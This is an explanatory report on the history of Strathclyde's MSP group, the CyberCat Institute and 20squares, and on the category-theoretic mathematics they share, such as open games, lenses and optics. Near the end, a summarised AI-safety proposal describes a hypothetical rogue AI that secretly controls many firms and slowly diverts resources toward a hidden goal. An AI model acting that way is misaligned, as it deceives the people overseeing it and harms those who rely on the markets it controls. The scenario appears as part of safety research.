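# The Strathclyde MSP group, the CyberCat Institute and the applied category theory community

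## The Strathclyde group and its early work on compositional game theory

The Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group does research in theoretical computer science at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. The CyberCat Institute (Institute for Categorical Cybernetics) uses category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to study control, learning and strategic choice. It began as a research network in 2022 and became a nonprofit in 2024. The two organisations are separate but share some people and mathematics. Much of that mathematics goes back to a theory of games that reached Strathclyde in 2015. Both organisations belong to the wider applied category theory research community, some of whose members now work on AI safety with public funding.

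### A programming languages group

According to its *People* page, the Mathematically Structured Programming Group began on 1 July 2008, within the Department of Computer and Information Sciences. Its first professor was Neil Ghani, a category theorist who came from Nottingham. Ghani writes in a short autobiographical page, *Professor Neil Ghani*, that he moved partly to found the group. The University of Strathclyde's *People* page calls him "one of the co-founders". By August 2011 the staff also included Patricia Johann, Conor McBride, Peter Hancock and Robert Atkey, with six PhD students.

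On its home page, the Mathematically Structured Programming Group says it aims to understand computation mathematically and to turn that understanding into the next generation of programming languages. The wording has hardly changed since 2012. The group's tools then were category theory, type theory and functional programming, and logic has since gained its own heading. Functional programming means writing programs as functions from inputs to outputs, as far as possible without hidden side effects. Type theory assigns every expression a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers". In richer type theories, a type can express a property, and a program of that type amounts to a proof that the property holds.

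In a job advert from July 2013, preserved in its *Older news*, the Mathematically Structured Programming Group informally summarised its work as Ghani's category theory, McBride's functional programming and type theory, and Clemens Kupke's databases and coalgebra (the mathematics of systems that keep running and that an observer knows only through their behaviour). It did not list game theory, and it wanted a colleague who would bring "something new and exciting".

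### Categories and compositionality

A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining arrows end to end. If f is an arrow from X to Y and g is an arrow from Y to Z, the rule gives an arrow g∘f from X to Z. When three arrows follow one another, the result must be the same whichever pair is joined first. Every object must also have an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is joined with unchanged.

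Making breakfast roughly illustrates how a category works. The objects are coffee beans, ground coffee and a pot of coffee. Grinding is an arrow from beans to grounds, brewing is an arrow from grounds to the pot, and joining the two gives an arrow from beans to the pot. Many categories in this field also let processes run side by side, such as making toast while the coffee brews.

Compositionality means that a whole can be described from its parts and the way they are joined. The time it takes to make breakfast is compositional, because the times of steps done in sequence add up, and steps done in parallel take as long as the slowest one. But if running the kettle and the toaster together blows a fuse, someone who had studied each appliance alone and knew nothing of the wiring would not have predicted it.

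Programmers rely on compositionality because it lets them build large systems out of pieces they already understand. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues point out in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016) that the idea is barely known in many other fields. Applied category theory is the attempt to bring it to those fields by using categories to model systems outside pure mathematics. Jules Hedges, the central figure in what follows, puts compositionality first among the approach's benefits in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022).

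Games seem poorly suited to a compositional treatment, because two maximisers joined together do not always behave like one larger maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect and end up with 1. A single agent maximising their total would have chosen cooperation for both.

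Repeating the game makes it even harder to treat compositionally, because cooperation can then be a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), although it never is in a single round. Ghani and colleagues call such effects emergent and admit that a compositional model of game theory is "somewhat surprising". Their solution was the open game, a piece of a game with inputs and outputs, in which each player's best response depends on a simplified description of everything outside the piece.

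### How game theory reached Glasgow

The idea did not start at Strathclyde. Hedges told its story in a blog post, *The pre-history of open games*, written after a major conference had accepted the paper. The post is one participant's recollection, and Hedges says where it is hazy, but its dates fit those in MSP's news.

In 2014 Hedges was a PhD student in London, working with Paulo Oliva on games defined by selection functions (rules that pick the acceptable choices given the payoffs). Viktor Winschel had been telling Hedges that mathematical economics needed new foundations, and by the end of that year Hedges was explicitly asking how to make game theory compositional. From January to April 2015 Hedges was a visiting student in the economics department at Mannheim and spent every day with Winschel and Philipp Zahn.

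Hedges worked partly by brute force, writing candidate definitions in the programming language Haskell and using its interpreter to check and test them. A preliminary report dated 17 February 2015 already contained the phrase "open games". Winschel sent the report to several contacts in computer science departments, and only Ghani replied, with enthusiasm. Hedges found the working definition a little later. They had eliminated every option except the one they thought least likely and, after a gloomy evening in Mannheim's Irish pub, found the next morning that it worked.

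The core definition existed before the visits to Glasgow began. The Mathematically Structured Programming Group recorded Hedges as a visitor on 25–29 August 2015, Winschel on 19–23 October 2015, and Hedges again on 15–16 September 2016. Ghani's contribution was at first mostly exposition. Reviewers for a 2015 conference had rejected Hedges's solo paper as too preliminary. Hedges thought the writing was also a problem and recruited Ghani as co-author. Ghani rewrote most of the paper under a new title, *A compositional approach to economic game theory*.

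People date the paper to either 2016 or 2018, and the two dates can refer to quite different documents. The preprint first appeared in March 2016, when by Hedges's account it would still have been the two-author version. An invited submission to a journal special issue then spent perhaps a year under review before the editors asked for major revisions, which Hedges counts as a rejection. By late 2017 the paper had its present title, *Compositional Game Theory*, and Winschel and Zahn had joined as authors. Both felt that they had not received credit for their early work, and Hedges came to agree, but is explicit that the mathematical definition was Hedges's own. The four authors published the final version, which shared no text with its predecessor, at the 2018 conference on Logic in Computer Science.

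In between, the group held the first Open Games Workshop in Livingstone Tower on 10–11 July 2017. On the Mathematically Structured Programming Group's *Open Games Workshop* page, it promised "a radical new foundation for economics and smart contracts" (smart contracts are agreements that a program carries out automatically, usually on a blockchain). The workshop's more modest practical aim was to build a network of people working on open games and to find others with problems to solve.

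Seventeen people took part, including Ghani, Hedges, Winschel and Zahn. Ghani gave the introduction, Hedges spoke on maps between open games, and Mirzhan Irkegulov presented an implementation in Haskell. Four of the ten talks were about Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated decisions under chance, including their use at Scottish Power and Scottish Water. Jelle Herold introduced blockchains and Winschel spoke on smart contracts. The main paper on compositional game theory had not yet been accepted for publication.

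Some of the regular MSP staff also took up the subject. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) cites a 2018 journal article on repeated open games by Ghani, Kupke, Alasdair Lambert and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg. All four belonged to the group and had been at the workshop. Hedges, who invented open games, had meanwhile gone to Oxford as a postdoc, so the group was doing its own research on them before he had a job at Strathclyde.

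### The cybernetics circle

Hedges proposed the term "categorical cybernetics" in 2019 for using category theory to study control, learning and strategic choice in complex systems. The people who would work on it gathered in Glasgow over about two years. In *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2023) recalls arriving in the same year as Hedges and finding Bruno Gavranović already there, working on a categorical account of machine learning.

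| Person | Joined MSP | Role and supervisors | Group's listing, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Gavranović | October 2019 | PhD student of Ghani | Alumnus, defended thesis in 2023 |
| Jules Hedges | September 2020 | Chancellor's Fellow | Alumnus |
| Matteo Capucci | October 2020 | PhD student of Ghani and Scott Cunningham | PhD student |
| Eigil Rischel | October 2020 | PhD student of Radu Mardare and Ghani | Alumnus, defended thesis in 2025 |
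| André Videla | October 2020 | PhD student of Atkey and McBride | PhD student |
| Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto | July 2021 | PhD student of Hedges | Alumnus, defended thesis in 2025 |
| Jade Master | August 2021 | Researcher | Alumna |

The group was more than Hedges's own lab, and Ghani's part in it is easy to underrate. Ghani supervised or co-supervised three of the five doctoral students in the table, while Hedges was the main supervisor of only one. Videla worked under two type theorists. Another student, Dylan Braithwaite, also worked under Hedges. The University of Strathclyde's *Dr Jules Hedges* page dates Braithwaite's studentship from 2021 and lists Hedges as a co-investigator on Capucci's.

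Ghani also did much of the teaching. On 25 September 2020, the group announced that he was giving weekly tutorials on open games for newcomers, with recordings online. Hedges had joined the staff a few weeks earlier, and the new students started a few days later. Glynn Winskel, who worked on distributed games and event structures, had arrived on the same day as Hedges. In 2014, before open games, Hedges had considered event structures as one of the routes to compositional games.

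Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Rischel soon prepared a joint talk, *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (2021), for the 2021 applied category theory conference. All four listed the MSP group as their affiliation. The group hosted the next conference in the series in July 2022. When the CyberCat network began that year, Hedges was on MSP's staff and Capucci was one of its PhD students.

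### Departures, and who remains

The group now lists Hedges and Ghani as alumni, but neither has a documented leaving date. The news page of the Mathematically Structured Programming Group runs to October 2026 and includes even summer interns, but it doesn't mention either departure. In January 2025 the group welcomed Fiona Blackett, who was starting a PhD with Hedges. The University of Strathclyde still listed both Hedges and Ghani as faculty in May 2025, and the group had moved both to its alumni list by December 2025. They most likely left during 2025, but even this is tentative because staff pages can be months out of date.

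Ghani and Hedges both had outside work before their names moved. In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) reported in February 2025 that the AI start-up Symbolica had hired Ghani. He also named Ghani, Hedges, Master, Videla and Braithwaite among the people working for Glaive, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a nonprofit company that applies category theory to checking AI systems. Baez described Capucci as an independent researcher, but the group still listed him as a PhD student ten months later, so its student list is a poor guide to who was working in the department.

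Some collaborations continued after people left the group. In July 2026 Ghani presented a conference paper on tree data structures with Nordvall Forsberg and Samuel Fish, a current MSP student. Innovate UK's job advert *Agentic AI Security and Privacy Research Engineer (KTP Associate 1)*, which closed the following month, names Ghani as CSO of Kodamai, a Glasgow start-up building AI agents. The group still listed Blackett and Braithwaite as Hedges's students in December 2025.

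Nordvall Forsberg now leads the group. The other academic staff in December 2025 were McBride, Kupke, Atkey, Guillaume Allais, Ross Horne, Jan de Muijnck-Hughes and Vikraman Choudhury. Axel Ljungström joined as a lecturer in September 2026. Members' stated interests range from dependent types (types that can depend on values, such as "list of length five") to concurrency and security protocols. None of the eight staff from December 2025 lists games or cybernetics as a current interest, although Kupke and Nordvall Forsberg have both published on open games.

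Most of the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) Group's work has no visible connection to CyberCat, and this was also true when Hedges was there. The group's *Events* page lists 18 entries from 2011 to 2025. These include the Open Games Workshop and the 2022 applied category theory conference, but most of the others concern programming languages, types or coalgebra. In autumn 2026, the news page listed five recent papers, on subjects including infinite ordinal numbers and the representation of plane graphs in Agda, a programming language that can also check proofs.

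In July 2025, the University of Strathclyde's page *Mathematically structured programming* still carried an older description of the group, which covered several projects and gave one paragraph to Hedges's open games. A year later that paragraph was gone. This is weak evidence of a change of direction, because the university had also removed the paragraphs on the other projects. One of those projects was AISEC, in which Atkey and partners at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh applied type theory to building and verifying AI systems. Some of MSP's work on AI therefore took place outside the cybernetics circle.

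## Who founded the CyberCat Institute and how it is organised

In 2022 Hedges and others began using the name CyberCat for work outside the university. The name has since referred to both an informal network of researchers and a registered nonprofit. A company called 20squares shares people and software with them, so the three are easy to confuse.

| Organisation | Began | What it is |
|---|---|---|
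| CyberCat network | 2022 | Informal group of researchers in categorical cybernetics and applied category theory |
| 20squares | 2023 | For-profit company that grew out of the network's software for analysing games |
| Institute for Categorical Cybernetics | 2024 | Nonprofit that supports the network and its spin-off companies |

The dates come from an account the CyberCat Institute gave in March 2025. According to the institute, the success of 20squares convinced the founders to set up the nonprofit, and the company provided the seed money (the institute doesn't give the amount). More often, a research institute comes first and companies grow out of it later.

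The CyberCat Institute was incorporated in 2024, but it already existed as a network under that name in 2022. Writing for the institute in May 2022, Hedges used the phrase "As founders of the CyberCat Institute" and gave a reason why "we created the Institute".

### Why the founders wanted a body outside a university

Hedges's 2022 argument for the institute was mainly about collaboration. They wrote that cybernetics is inherently interdisciplinary and that its practice extends to engineering, artificial intelligence, economics, ecology and political science. One purpose of the institute was to make work across those fields easier than it is in a university. Hedges also wanted it to apply the mathematics to actual problems, but left the details for a future post.

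By March 2025 the institute was making a much more commercial case for itself. Its founders believed that very abstract mathematics can have immediate social and economic value, and that for-profit companies are the best way to demonstrate it. They expected promising technologies to emerge from informal exchange among researchers, practitioners and company founders. They also wanted to keep administration light and avoid "common pitfalls" in academic technology transfer, in which universities license their researchers' inventions or build companies around them. The institute doesn't name the pitfalls or compare its results with a university's, so its account is good evidence of the founders' motives but doesn't show that their model works better.

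The nonprofit had a fairly narrow role, handling activities that need a legal entity, such as applying for research funding and contracting for applied research, especially on open-source software. The informal network, which the institute calls an "invisible college", remained central. The institute planned to become fully staffed, hold regular conferences and summer schools, and publish its own periodicals in the near future, but it gave priority to spin-offs.

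### From the Open Game Engine to 20squares

20squares grew out of the Open Game Engine, open-source software for building a game from smaller pieces and checking whether the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Users write their models in an extension of Haskell. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) credits Hedges, Zahn, Videla and Sjoerd Visscher with a program called "Open Games in Haskell", apparently the engine's forerunner. That program was in Hedges's personal code repository, and the engine's repository later carried the institute's name.

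Much of the early work concerned Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. On its *Open Game Engine* project page, the CyberCat Institute reports a grant from the Ethereum Foundation for analysing the incentives in such contracts. The institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling Part 2* (2022) works through a simplified version of the system by which Ethereum's participants agree on the next block of transactions. One participant, the proposer, can add a block to the chain, and two validators then vote on which block is the legitimate latest one. Each of the three earns a reward in the following round if their choice lies on the chain with the most votes. When everyone sees the same chain and behaves honestly, nobody gains by deviating.

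The developers then supposed that the previous round's proposer had held back a block and released it late. The validators faced two rival blocks, neither with any votes. If both validators voted for the honest block, neither could gain by switching, but the same was true if both voted for the attacker's block. Choosing at random was not an equilibrium, because the validators might split their votes and lose their rewards. In this model the rewards encourage validators to agree with each other, even if the block they agree on is the attacker's.

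Other researchers had already described this kind of attack, so the engine reproduced a known weakness. The model also left out time, so the analysts had to add the late block by hand. They acknowledged that the engine had difficulty with games in which a player chooses when to act.

*Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services* (Bacha, Genovese and Zahn, 2023) describes a job that 20squares did for a paying client, Manifold Finance. Every Ethereum transaction uses "gas", a measure of computation, and the price of gas tends to rise when the network is busy. If the price doubles before a transaction goes through, so does the fee. Manifold was considering a service that would let customers reserve gas for a future block at the current price. The customer would gain if the price rose, and Manifold would gain if it fell.

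20squares found that the deal makes sense only if both sides are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat worse average outcome for more certainty. The researchers who designed the reservation scheme had already reached that conclusion. The new model added detailed figures for how high the fee had to be at different levels of risk aversion. Bacha worked for Manifold, so this account comes from the company and its client, who are describing their own project.

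The same paper describes 20squares UG, a German limited company, as a consultancy specialising in mechanism design, which means writing rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. It credits the engine to the institute and the model of Manifold's service to 20squares. The company therefore seems to sell analysis done with the software, while the software stays open source.

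### The evidence for each founder

The institute's accounts of 2022 and 2025 refer to founders in the plural but do not list them. Only Hedges has a clearly documented claim to be one. In its biography *Jules Hedges*, the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that promotes emerging science and technology, calls Hedges a co-founder of both the CyberCat Institute and 20squares, and a Strathclyde lecturer "by day". This is consistent with Hedges's own wording in 2022. The CyberCat Institute's nonprofit registration papers would be the best place to look for other founders' names.

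Philipp Zahn is the most plausible second founder, but the evidence does not confirm it. Zahn had worked on open games since Hedges's months in Mannheim in 2015, and later wrote *Bayesian Open Games* with Hedges and Joe Bolt, a paper on games with incomplete information. The institute's June 2022 post links to a talk that "Philipp" had just given at an Ethereum event in Amsterdam, and Zahn signed the Manifold paper as a member of 20squares.

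A post on the institute's website also links Zahn to the institute itself. It describes a workshop in Edinburgh that "Philipp and myself from the CyberCat Institute" had organised with researchers from other groups. The writer is almost certainly Hedges. The GitHub user bmorphism kept a copy of the website in *cybercatsup*, last active on 22 November 2024. Zahn was evidently central to both organisations, which makes a founding role likely but doesn't prove one.

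Fabrizio Genovese studied pure mathematics in Naples and Siena before starting a doctorate at Oxford, according to his University of Oxford profile, *Fabrizio Romano Genovese*. At Oxford he worked on categorical quantum mechanics, which treats quantum processes as arrows that can be joined together, and on extending it to infinite-dimensional systems. He also used category theory to model how words and concepts carry meaning.

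In his speaker biography for Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference (*Fabrizio Romano Genovese*), Genovese says he then worked for years with Statebox on graphical programming languages whose programs are correct by construction. On 13 October 2022 he and Zahn gave a two-hour Devcon workshop called "Compositionality: The 10x Engineer Secret Sauce". His biography mentions open games, but neither CyberCat nor 20squares. By 2023 he was signing papers as part of 20squares. This shows that he had a role in the company, but not that he helped found it or the institute.

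The case for Matteo Capucci as a founder is weaker still. He helped to develop the theory, but his documented affiliation in those years was Strathclyde. He gave the MSP group as his affiliation in a December 2022 talk, *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, 2022). The University of Strathclyde's record, *Matteo Capucci*, dates his studentship from October 2020 to October 2024. Neither source gives him a founding role at CyberCat.

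Daniele Palombi works across the same organisations but has no documented part in founding them. According to Foresight Institute's *Daniele Palombi*, he is a researcher at the CyberCat Institute and a consultant at 20squares, where he coordinates research and development. He also works on game theory, agent-based modelling and policy in the Geostrategic Dynamics team at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

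Palombi and Genovese had worked together before the network began. *Fibre optics* (2021) cites *Escrows are optics*, a paper they wrote that year with Fosco Loregian. In an escrow, a third party holds a payment until the agreed conditions are met. Optics, which describe two-way processes mathematically, later became one of the institute's main tools.

### Strathclyde's connection to the institute

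There is no documented formal tie between Strathclyde and the institute. The institute's March 2025 account names no university as an owner, partner or funder. The closest evidence is on the CyberCat Institute project page, which credits work on the foundations of categorical cybernetics to academic collaborators "based mainly at the MSP Group in Glasgow". Researchers can collaborate like this without any agreement between their employers.

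The two also appear to be in different jurisdictions. The CyberCat Institute describes itself as an "EU-based nonprofit organisation" without naming the country, and Strathclyde is in the UK. Hedges was involved in both, including after the nonprofit was incorporated. The news in the MSP group's *Recent MSP publications* lists a new PhD student starting with him in January 2025.

### Spin-offs and their reported results

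The institute planned to turn one or two technologies a year into independent companies, and reported one in 2023 and two more in 2024. It described 20squares as fully operational, independent and profitable. The newer ventures were a dynamic pricing engine, whose first major corporate client was an international airline, and a "novel approach to quantum cryptography", which had received "significant venture funding".

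These results are hard to check because the CyberCat Institute does not name the two newer ventures, the airline or the investors, and gives no figures for revenue or funding. The nonprofit's own contribution is also unclear, since 20squares came first and the institute attributes the 2024 ventures to the wider CyberCat network. The institute's next candidates were several forms of compositional machine learning and applications to hard problems in microeconomics.

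One of the institute's research projects is relevant to the pricing business. The institute says on its project page that it is investigating whether pricing algorithms might collude, for example by learning to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them. The researchers train the algorithms in simulated markets built on the Open Game Engine. The institute doesn't say whether this project and the pricing engine share code or people.

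### From economic theory to AI governance

In what appears to be an older description, the CyberCat Institute gave its primary focus as "machine learning and economic theory" and called itself "neither academic nor startup". Its home page has since carried the motto "Governance and control for the age of AI". The institute now says it wants to produce theory and software for keeping control of systems that learn and make decisions, in the interest of both their users and humanity.

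The institute has not said when it made the change. The November 2024 copy of its site has the older description, and the March 2025 account doesn't mention AI governance, so the motto probably came later. This is a guess, because a website can keep an old description on one page after a new motto appears on another.

The institute's interest in AI safety goes back further. Its blog resumed in November 2023 after a gap of 17 months. According to the institute's summary, one of the first new posts proposed building simulations to study the risks of advanced AI making economic decisions in supply chains and markets. Two more posts on AI safety followed by April 2024. Governance was also an earlier interest. The Edinburgh workshop, *Mathematics for Governance Design*, brought together roughly equal numbers of social scientists and category theorists, and one of its themes was how large groups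 of people can organise themselves.

The motto therefore gave more prominence to subjects the institute had already taken up. Judging by its blog, its daily research changed less than the motto's wording. The institute still lists only those three posts under AI safety, and its later posts are mostly about programming languages, machine learning and economics.

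## The mathematics the two groups share and its proposed uses in AI safety

Hedges defines cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems", and categorical cybernetics takes its scope from that definition. In the 2022 introduction for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges includes learning and strategic choice because both look like forms of control "with a certain amount of squinting". The word "cybernetics" has a poor reputation among academics. Hedges says the field went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, its supporters over-claimed, and it collapsed.

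The institute's own research is narrower than this definition and concentrates on processes in which some information flows backwards. The best-known example is backpropagation, which carries a neural network's errors back through its layers to show how each layer should change. Researchers at Strathclyde and the institute describe such processes with the same few constructions.

### Lenses, optics and parameters

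A lens is a pair of maps. The forward map S → A turns an input into an output. The backward map S × B → T takes the original input and feedback on the output, and returns feedback on the input. In the coffee example, grinding becomes a lens if its forward map turns beans into grounds and its backward map turns a complaint about the grounds into a complaint about the beans. The backward map also takes the original beans as input, because the right correction depends on them.

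Brewing can be a second lens, from grounds to coffee. Suppose grinding has the maps u: S → A and u*: S × B → T, and brewing has the maps v: A → C and v*: A × D → B. Joining them gives a new lens:

- forward: s ↦ v(u(s))
- backward: (s, d) ↦ u*(s, v*(u(s), d))

The beans go through the grinder and then the brewer. The drinker's complaint d goes the other way, becoming first a complaint about the grounds and then one about the beans.

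The backward formula uses u(s) a second time. This is harmless if grinding always gives the same result, but if chance is involved, a second run might produce different grounds. An optic avoids this with a residual, M, which carries information directly from the forward pass to the backward pass. The forward map goes from S to M and A together, and the backward map goes from M and B to T. A lens is the special case in which the residual is a copy of the input. Two optics count as the same if they differ only in how they store this information and the difference cannot be observed from outside.

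The Para construction gives a process an extra input, its parameter, such as the setting on the grinder. A map from X to Y becomes a map from M × X to Y, where M is now the set of settings. Joining two such processes gives one with both parameters. Applying Para to optics produces parametrised optics, in which a controller supplies the parameter and receives feedback on it. Capucci and colleagues call these systems "cybernetic" in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*. They add that whether a system contains an agent depends on how someone chooses to model it.

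### One step of learning

A minimal example is a "network" with one parameter, f(p, x) = px. Let p = 2 and x = 3, and suppose the correct output is 12. The loss, which measures the error, is ½(y − 12)², where y is the network's output.

1. The forward pass gives y = 2 × 3 = 6, so the loss is 18.
2. The derivative of the loss is y − 12 = −6. This is the feedback on the output, and its minus sign means that a larger output would reduce the loss.
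3. The backward pass multiplies the feedback by x to get the gradient for the parameter, 3 × −6 = −18. It also multiplies the feedback by p to get the feedback on the input, 2 × −6 = −12.
4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter to 2 − 0.1 × (−18) = 3.8. The output becomes 11.4 and the loss falls to 0.18.

If an earlier layer had produced the input 3, it would receive −12 as feedback on its own output and repeat the third step. The rule for composing lenses therefore combines the layers' derivatives in the same way as the chain rule in calculus. Gradient descent is also a lens. Its forward map passes the parameter on unchanged, and its backward map takes the parameter and its gradient and returns the new parameter.

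The method also works with values other than ordinary numbers. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) uses categories in which every map has a "reverse derivative", which generalises the backward pass in the third step. These include a category of Boolean circuits, which process only true and false values. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) describes parametrised lenses as the fundamental setting for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers.

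### A game with the same parts

In a game, the parameters are the players' strategies and the feedback is their payoffs. But a player in classical game theory needs more information than the learner above, because the player compares the payoffs that every available choice would give, rather than using a gradient at the current parameter.

A selection function describes how a player makes this comparison. It takes a map k from choices to payoffs and returns the acceptable choices. For a player who maximises their payoff, these are the choices x with k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. Other selection functions can describe players with other goals.

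In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the second player cooperates, the first player's map is cooperate ↦ 3 and defect ↦ 5, so the selection function returns "defect". When the second player defects, the map is cooperate ↦ 0 and defect ↦ 1, so the function again returns "defect". The same holds for the second player because the payoffs are symmetric.

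| Choices | Payoffs | Acceptable to the first player? | Acceptable to the second player? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | No, defecting pays 5 | No, defecting pays 5 |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | Yes | No, defecting pays 1 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 5 | No, defecting pays 1 | Yes |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only mutual defection satisfies both selection functions, so it is the game's only Nash equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. Capucci and colleagues call this way of combining two selection functions the Nash product, which keeps a pair of choices only if each player accepts their own choice while the other's stays fixed.

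They then let a single agent make both choices to maximise the total payoff, and the solution becomes mutual cooperation. The game's rules and payoffs stay the same, and only the part that describes who is choosing changes.

### What the two papers unified

Hedges's original 2015 open games did not separate a decision from the agent who makes it, which caused technical trouble when one agent made several decisions. In the 2021 framework, the game is a parametrised optic, and selection functions attached to its parameters describe the agents. Every such combination determines an open game, but an open game does not determine the combination, so the newer description contains more information.

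The same separation is useful in machine learning. Capucci and colleagues give what they describe as the first categorical account of a generative adversarial network. The network's generator produces fake samples, and its discriminator scores each sample by how unrealistic it looks. Both respond to the same training signal, but the generator uses gradient descent to lower the score of its fakes and the discriminator uses gradient ascent to raise it.

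The researchers draw the discriminator twice in their diagram, once for fake samples and once for real ones. To make both the same player, they copy its parameters on the forward pass and add the gradients on the backward pass. The single agent in the modified prisoner's dilemma adds two payoffs in much the same way.

The paper unified the structure through which information flows. The last part of the loop still differs, because a learner updates its parameters step by step while a game theorist looks directly for an equilibrium. The paper contains no experiments, and its benefit is a common language in which a result about one kind of system might carry over to another.

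Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards as it acts, was an obvious next case. In *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) took a first step with dynamic programming, an older family of methods that assumes a known model of the environment. A policy π chooses an action in each state, and a value function V estimates the long-run payoff from each state. One standard step improves the estimate:

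V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x)))

Here U is the immediate reward, f gives the next state, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The forward pass of the corresponding optic goes from the current state to the next one. Its backward pass discounts the estimated value of the next state and adds the immediate reward. Joining this optic to the old value function produces the improved one.

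One of their examples is an agent on a four-by-four grid with a reward of 1 in the top left corner. The initial policy is always to move up, and the initial value function is 1 in the corner and 0 elsewhere. The first improvement gives the square below the corner a value of β, say 0.9, and the second gives the next square down 0.81, so the effect of the reward spreads backwards along the agent's route.

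Composition covers only part of value iteration, since choosing a better policy still requires a search for the best action. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also admit that their treatment of Q-learning, which learns from experience without a known model, no longer makes essential use of optics. They had no proof within the theory of optics that the methods converge, and continuous time remained a serious problem.

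The idea dates from about 2016, when Hedges discussed it with Winschel and Zahn. In 2019 Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss implemented it for a model of emissions cuts and climate collapse, and checked the result against Barfuss's existing program. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) filled much of the gap in the theory. It presents dynamic programming, Monte Carlo methods (which learn from sampled outcomes), temporal difference learning (the family that includes Q-learning) and deep reinforcement learning as extreme cases of one general set-up.

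### From papers to a programming language

The institute has continued this work in smaller pieces on its blog. *Iteration with Optics* explains how to repeat a process. Almost every application outside game theory requires this, and researchers had been handling it "only semi-formally". *Colimits of Selection Functions* uses richer types to improve the category of selection functions from the 2021 paper, so that objects can be glued together in more ways.

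A more practical project is a programming language in which every program is an optic. The CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'programming languages'* lists four posts in the series *Foundations of Bidirectional Programming*, dated from 26 August 2024 to 3 January 2025. The first three develop the language's types and rules. In the fourth, the CyberCat Institute (2025) presents a working prototype for running programs in the language, called Aptwe.

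The main test was to differentiate x sin x². The programmer supplied the derivative of sine and built the product rule into multiplication, and Aptwe combined them into the correct answer, sin x² + 2x² cos x². Nobody had to specify that the derivative of x² is 2x, because squaring a number means copying it and multiplying the copies, and whenever Aptwe copies a number on the forward pass, it adds the two pieces of feedback on the backward pass.

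When values are true or false, the language combines feedback with "and" instead of addition. The developer chose this rule for compositional game theory, where an equilibrium has to satisfy every player. If the design works at scale, one language could express both learners and games.

Aptwe still needs work. Existing software can already differentiate x sin x², so the test shows that Aptwe's design is sound but doesn't add a new ability. The developer called Aptwe "absolutely horrendous to program in", partly because it identifies variables by position and not by name. Aptwe is meant to underlie a friendlier language, which the developer decided to work on sooner than planned.

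### AI in markets and supply chains

The CyberCat Institute published three proposals on AI safety on its blog between December 2023 and March 2024. The first, *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023), is about economic decisions that look independent but are not. For example, many firms might buy pricing software from the same supplier or consult the same large language model. Economic models that treat these firms as separate agents could then be badly wrong.

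The post's best evidence comes from systems much simpler than language models. A widely cited 2020 paper found that basic Q-learning programs settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium, as if the sellers were colluding. The institute's own research found that the effect depended on the training method and vanished when the programs trained independently in simulated markets. This is consistent with the worry about a shared supplier, but it doesn't show that language models would behave the same way, and the post says "virtually nothing" was known about them.

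The institute proposed to find out by simulation. Its Open Game Engine lets a modeller change how each player decides, and one version could already call a Q-learning program. The next step would be to call a language model. The institute also claimed that its economic models were a hundred times faster and cheaper to build than conventional ones, but it gave no comparison to support the figure.

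The post ends with a hypothetical scenario in which a rogue AI controls many supposedly independent firms. The institute thinks a deliberate crash would be terrible but recoverable. It thinks it would be much worse if the AI slowly diverted resources towards a secret goal, because complex supply chains can easily hide what happens inside them. The proposed simulations, however, deal mainly with accidental harm.

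### Keeping a state machine within a safe set

Jade Master, a former MSP researcher, wrote the second proposal, *How to stay locally safe in a global world* (2023). Master asks whether a state machine, a system that moves between states according to fixed rules, can ever leave a set of states that its owner considers safe. For a single machine, a simple method is to start with the possible initial states and keep adding every state that can follow them until no new ones appear. The machine is safe if all the collected states are in the safe set.

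Other machines can change this machine's state, which complicates the check. Jade Master represents the machines as points in a network, with arrows showing which machine can affect which. One could merge them all into a "total machine" and run the same check, but the total machine may be too large. In the longer version cross-posted to the institute's blog, Master (2024) therefore tries to work with the individual connections. The method follows the starting states along every route through the network that leads back to the original machine. If every route ends inside the safe set, the machine is safe.

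Master described the proof of this result as "half-completed". The post gives no algorithm, and a network with loops has infinitely many routes, so it isn't clear how much computation the method would save. The total machine is also defined to record only one machine's state at a time, and each change depends only on that state. So it can't represent an accident that happens only when two machines are in particular states at once, which is a common way for interacting systems to fail.

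### Preferences built into a neural network

Hedges wrote the third post, *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, for the CyberCat Institute in March 2024, in response to a paper on categorical deep learning by researchers at Google DeepMind and the start-up Symbolica. That paper extends the familiar idea of designing a network so that it respects a known structure in its data whatever it learns. For example, the layers of an image-processing network can be arranged so that shifting the picture shifts the network's response by the same amount.

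Hedges suggested doing the same for preferences. The designer would specify which states of the world the system should bring about or avoid, and the architecture would provably ensure that the system's actions followed those preferences. This protection would exist before training began, unlike supervision of a finished system. Hedges saw it as the first of several layers of defence, with supervision and other methods still needed.

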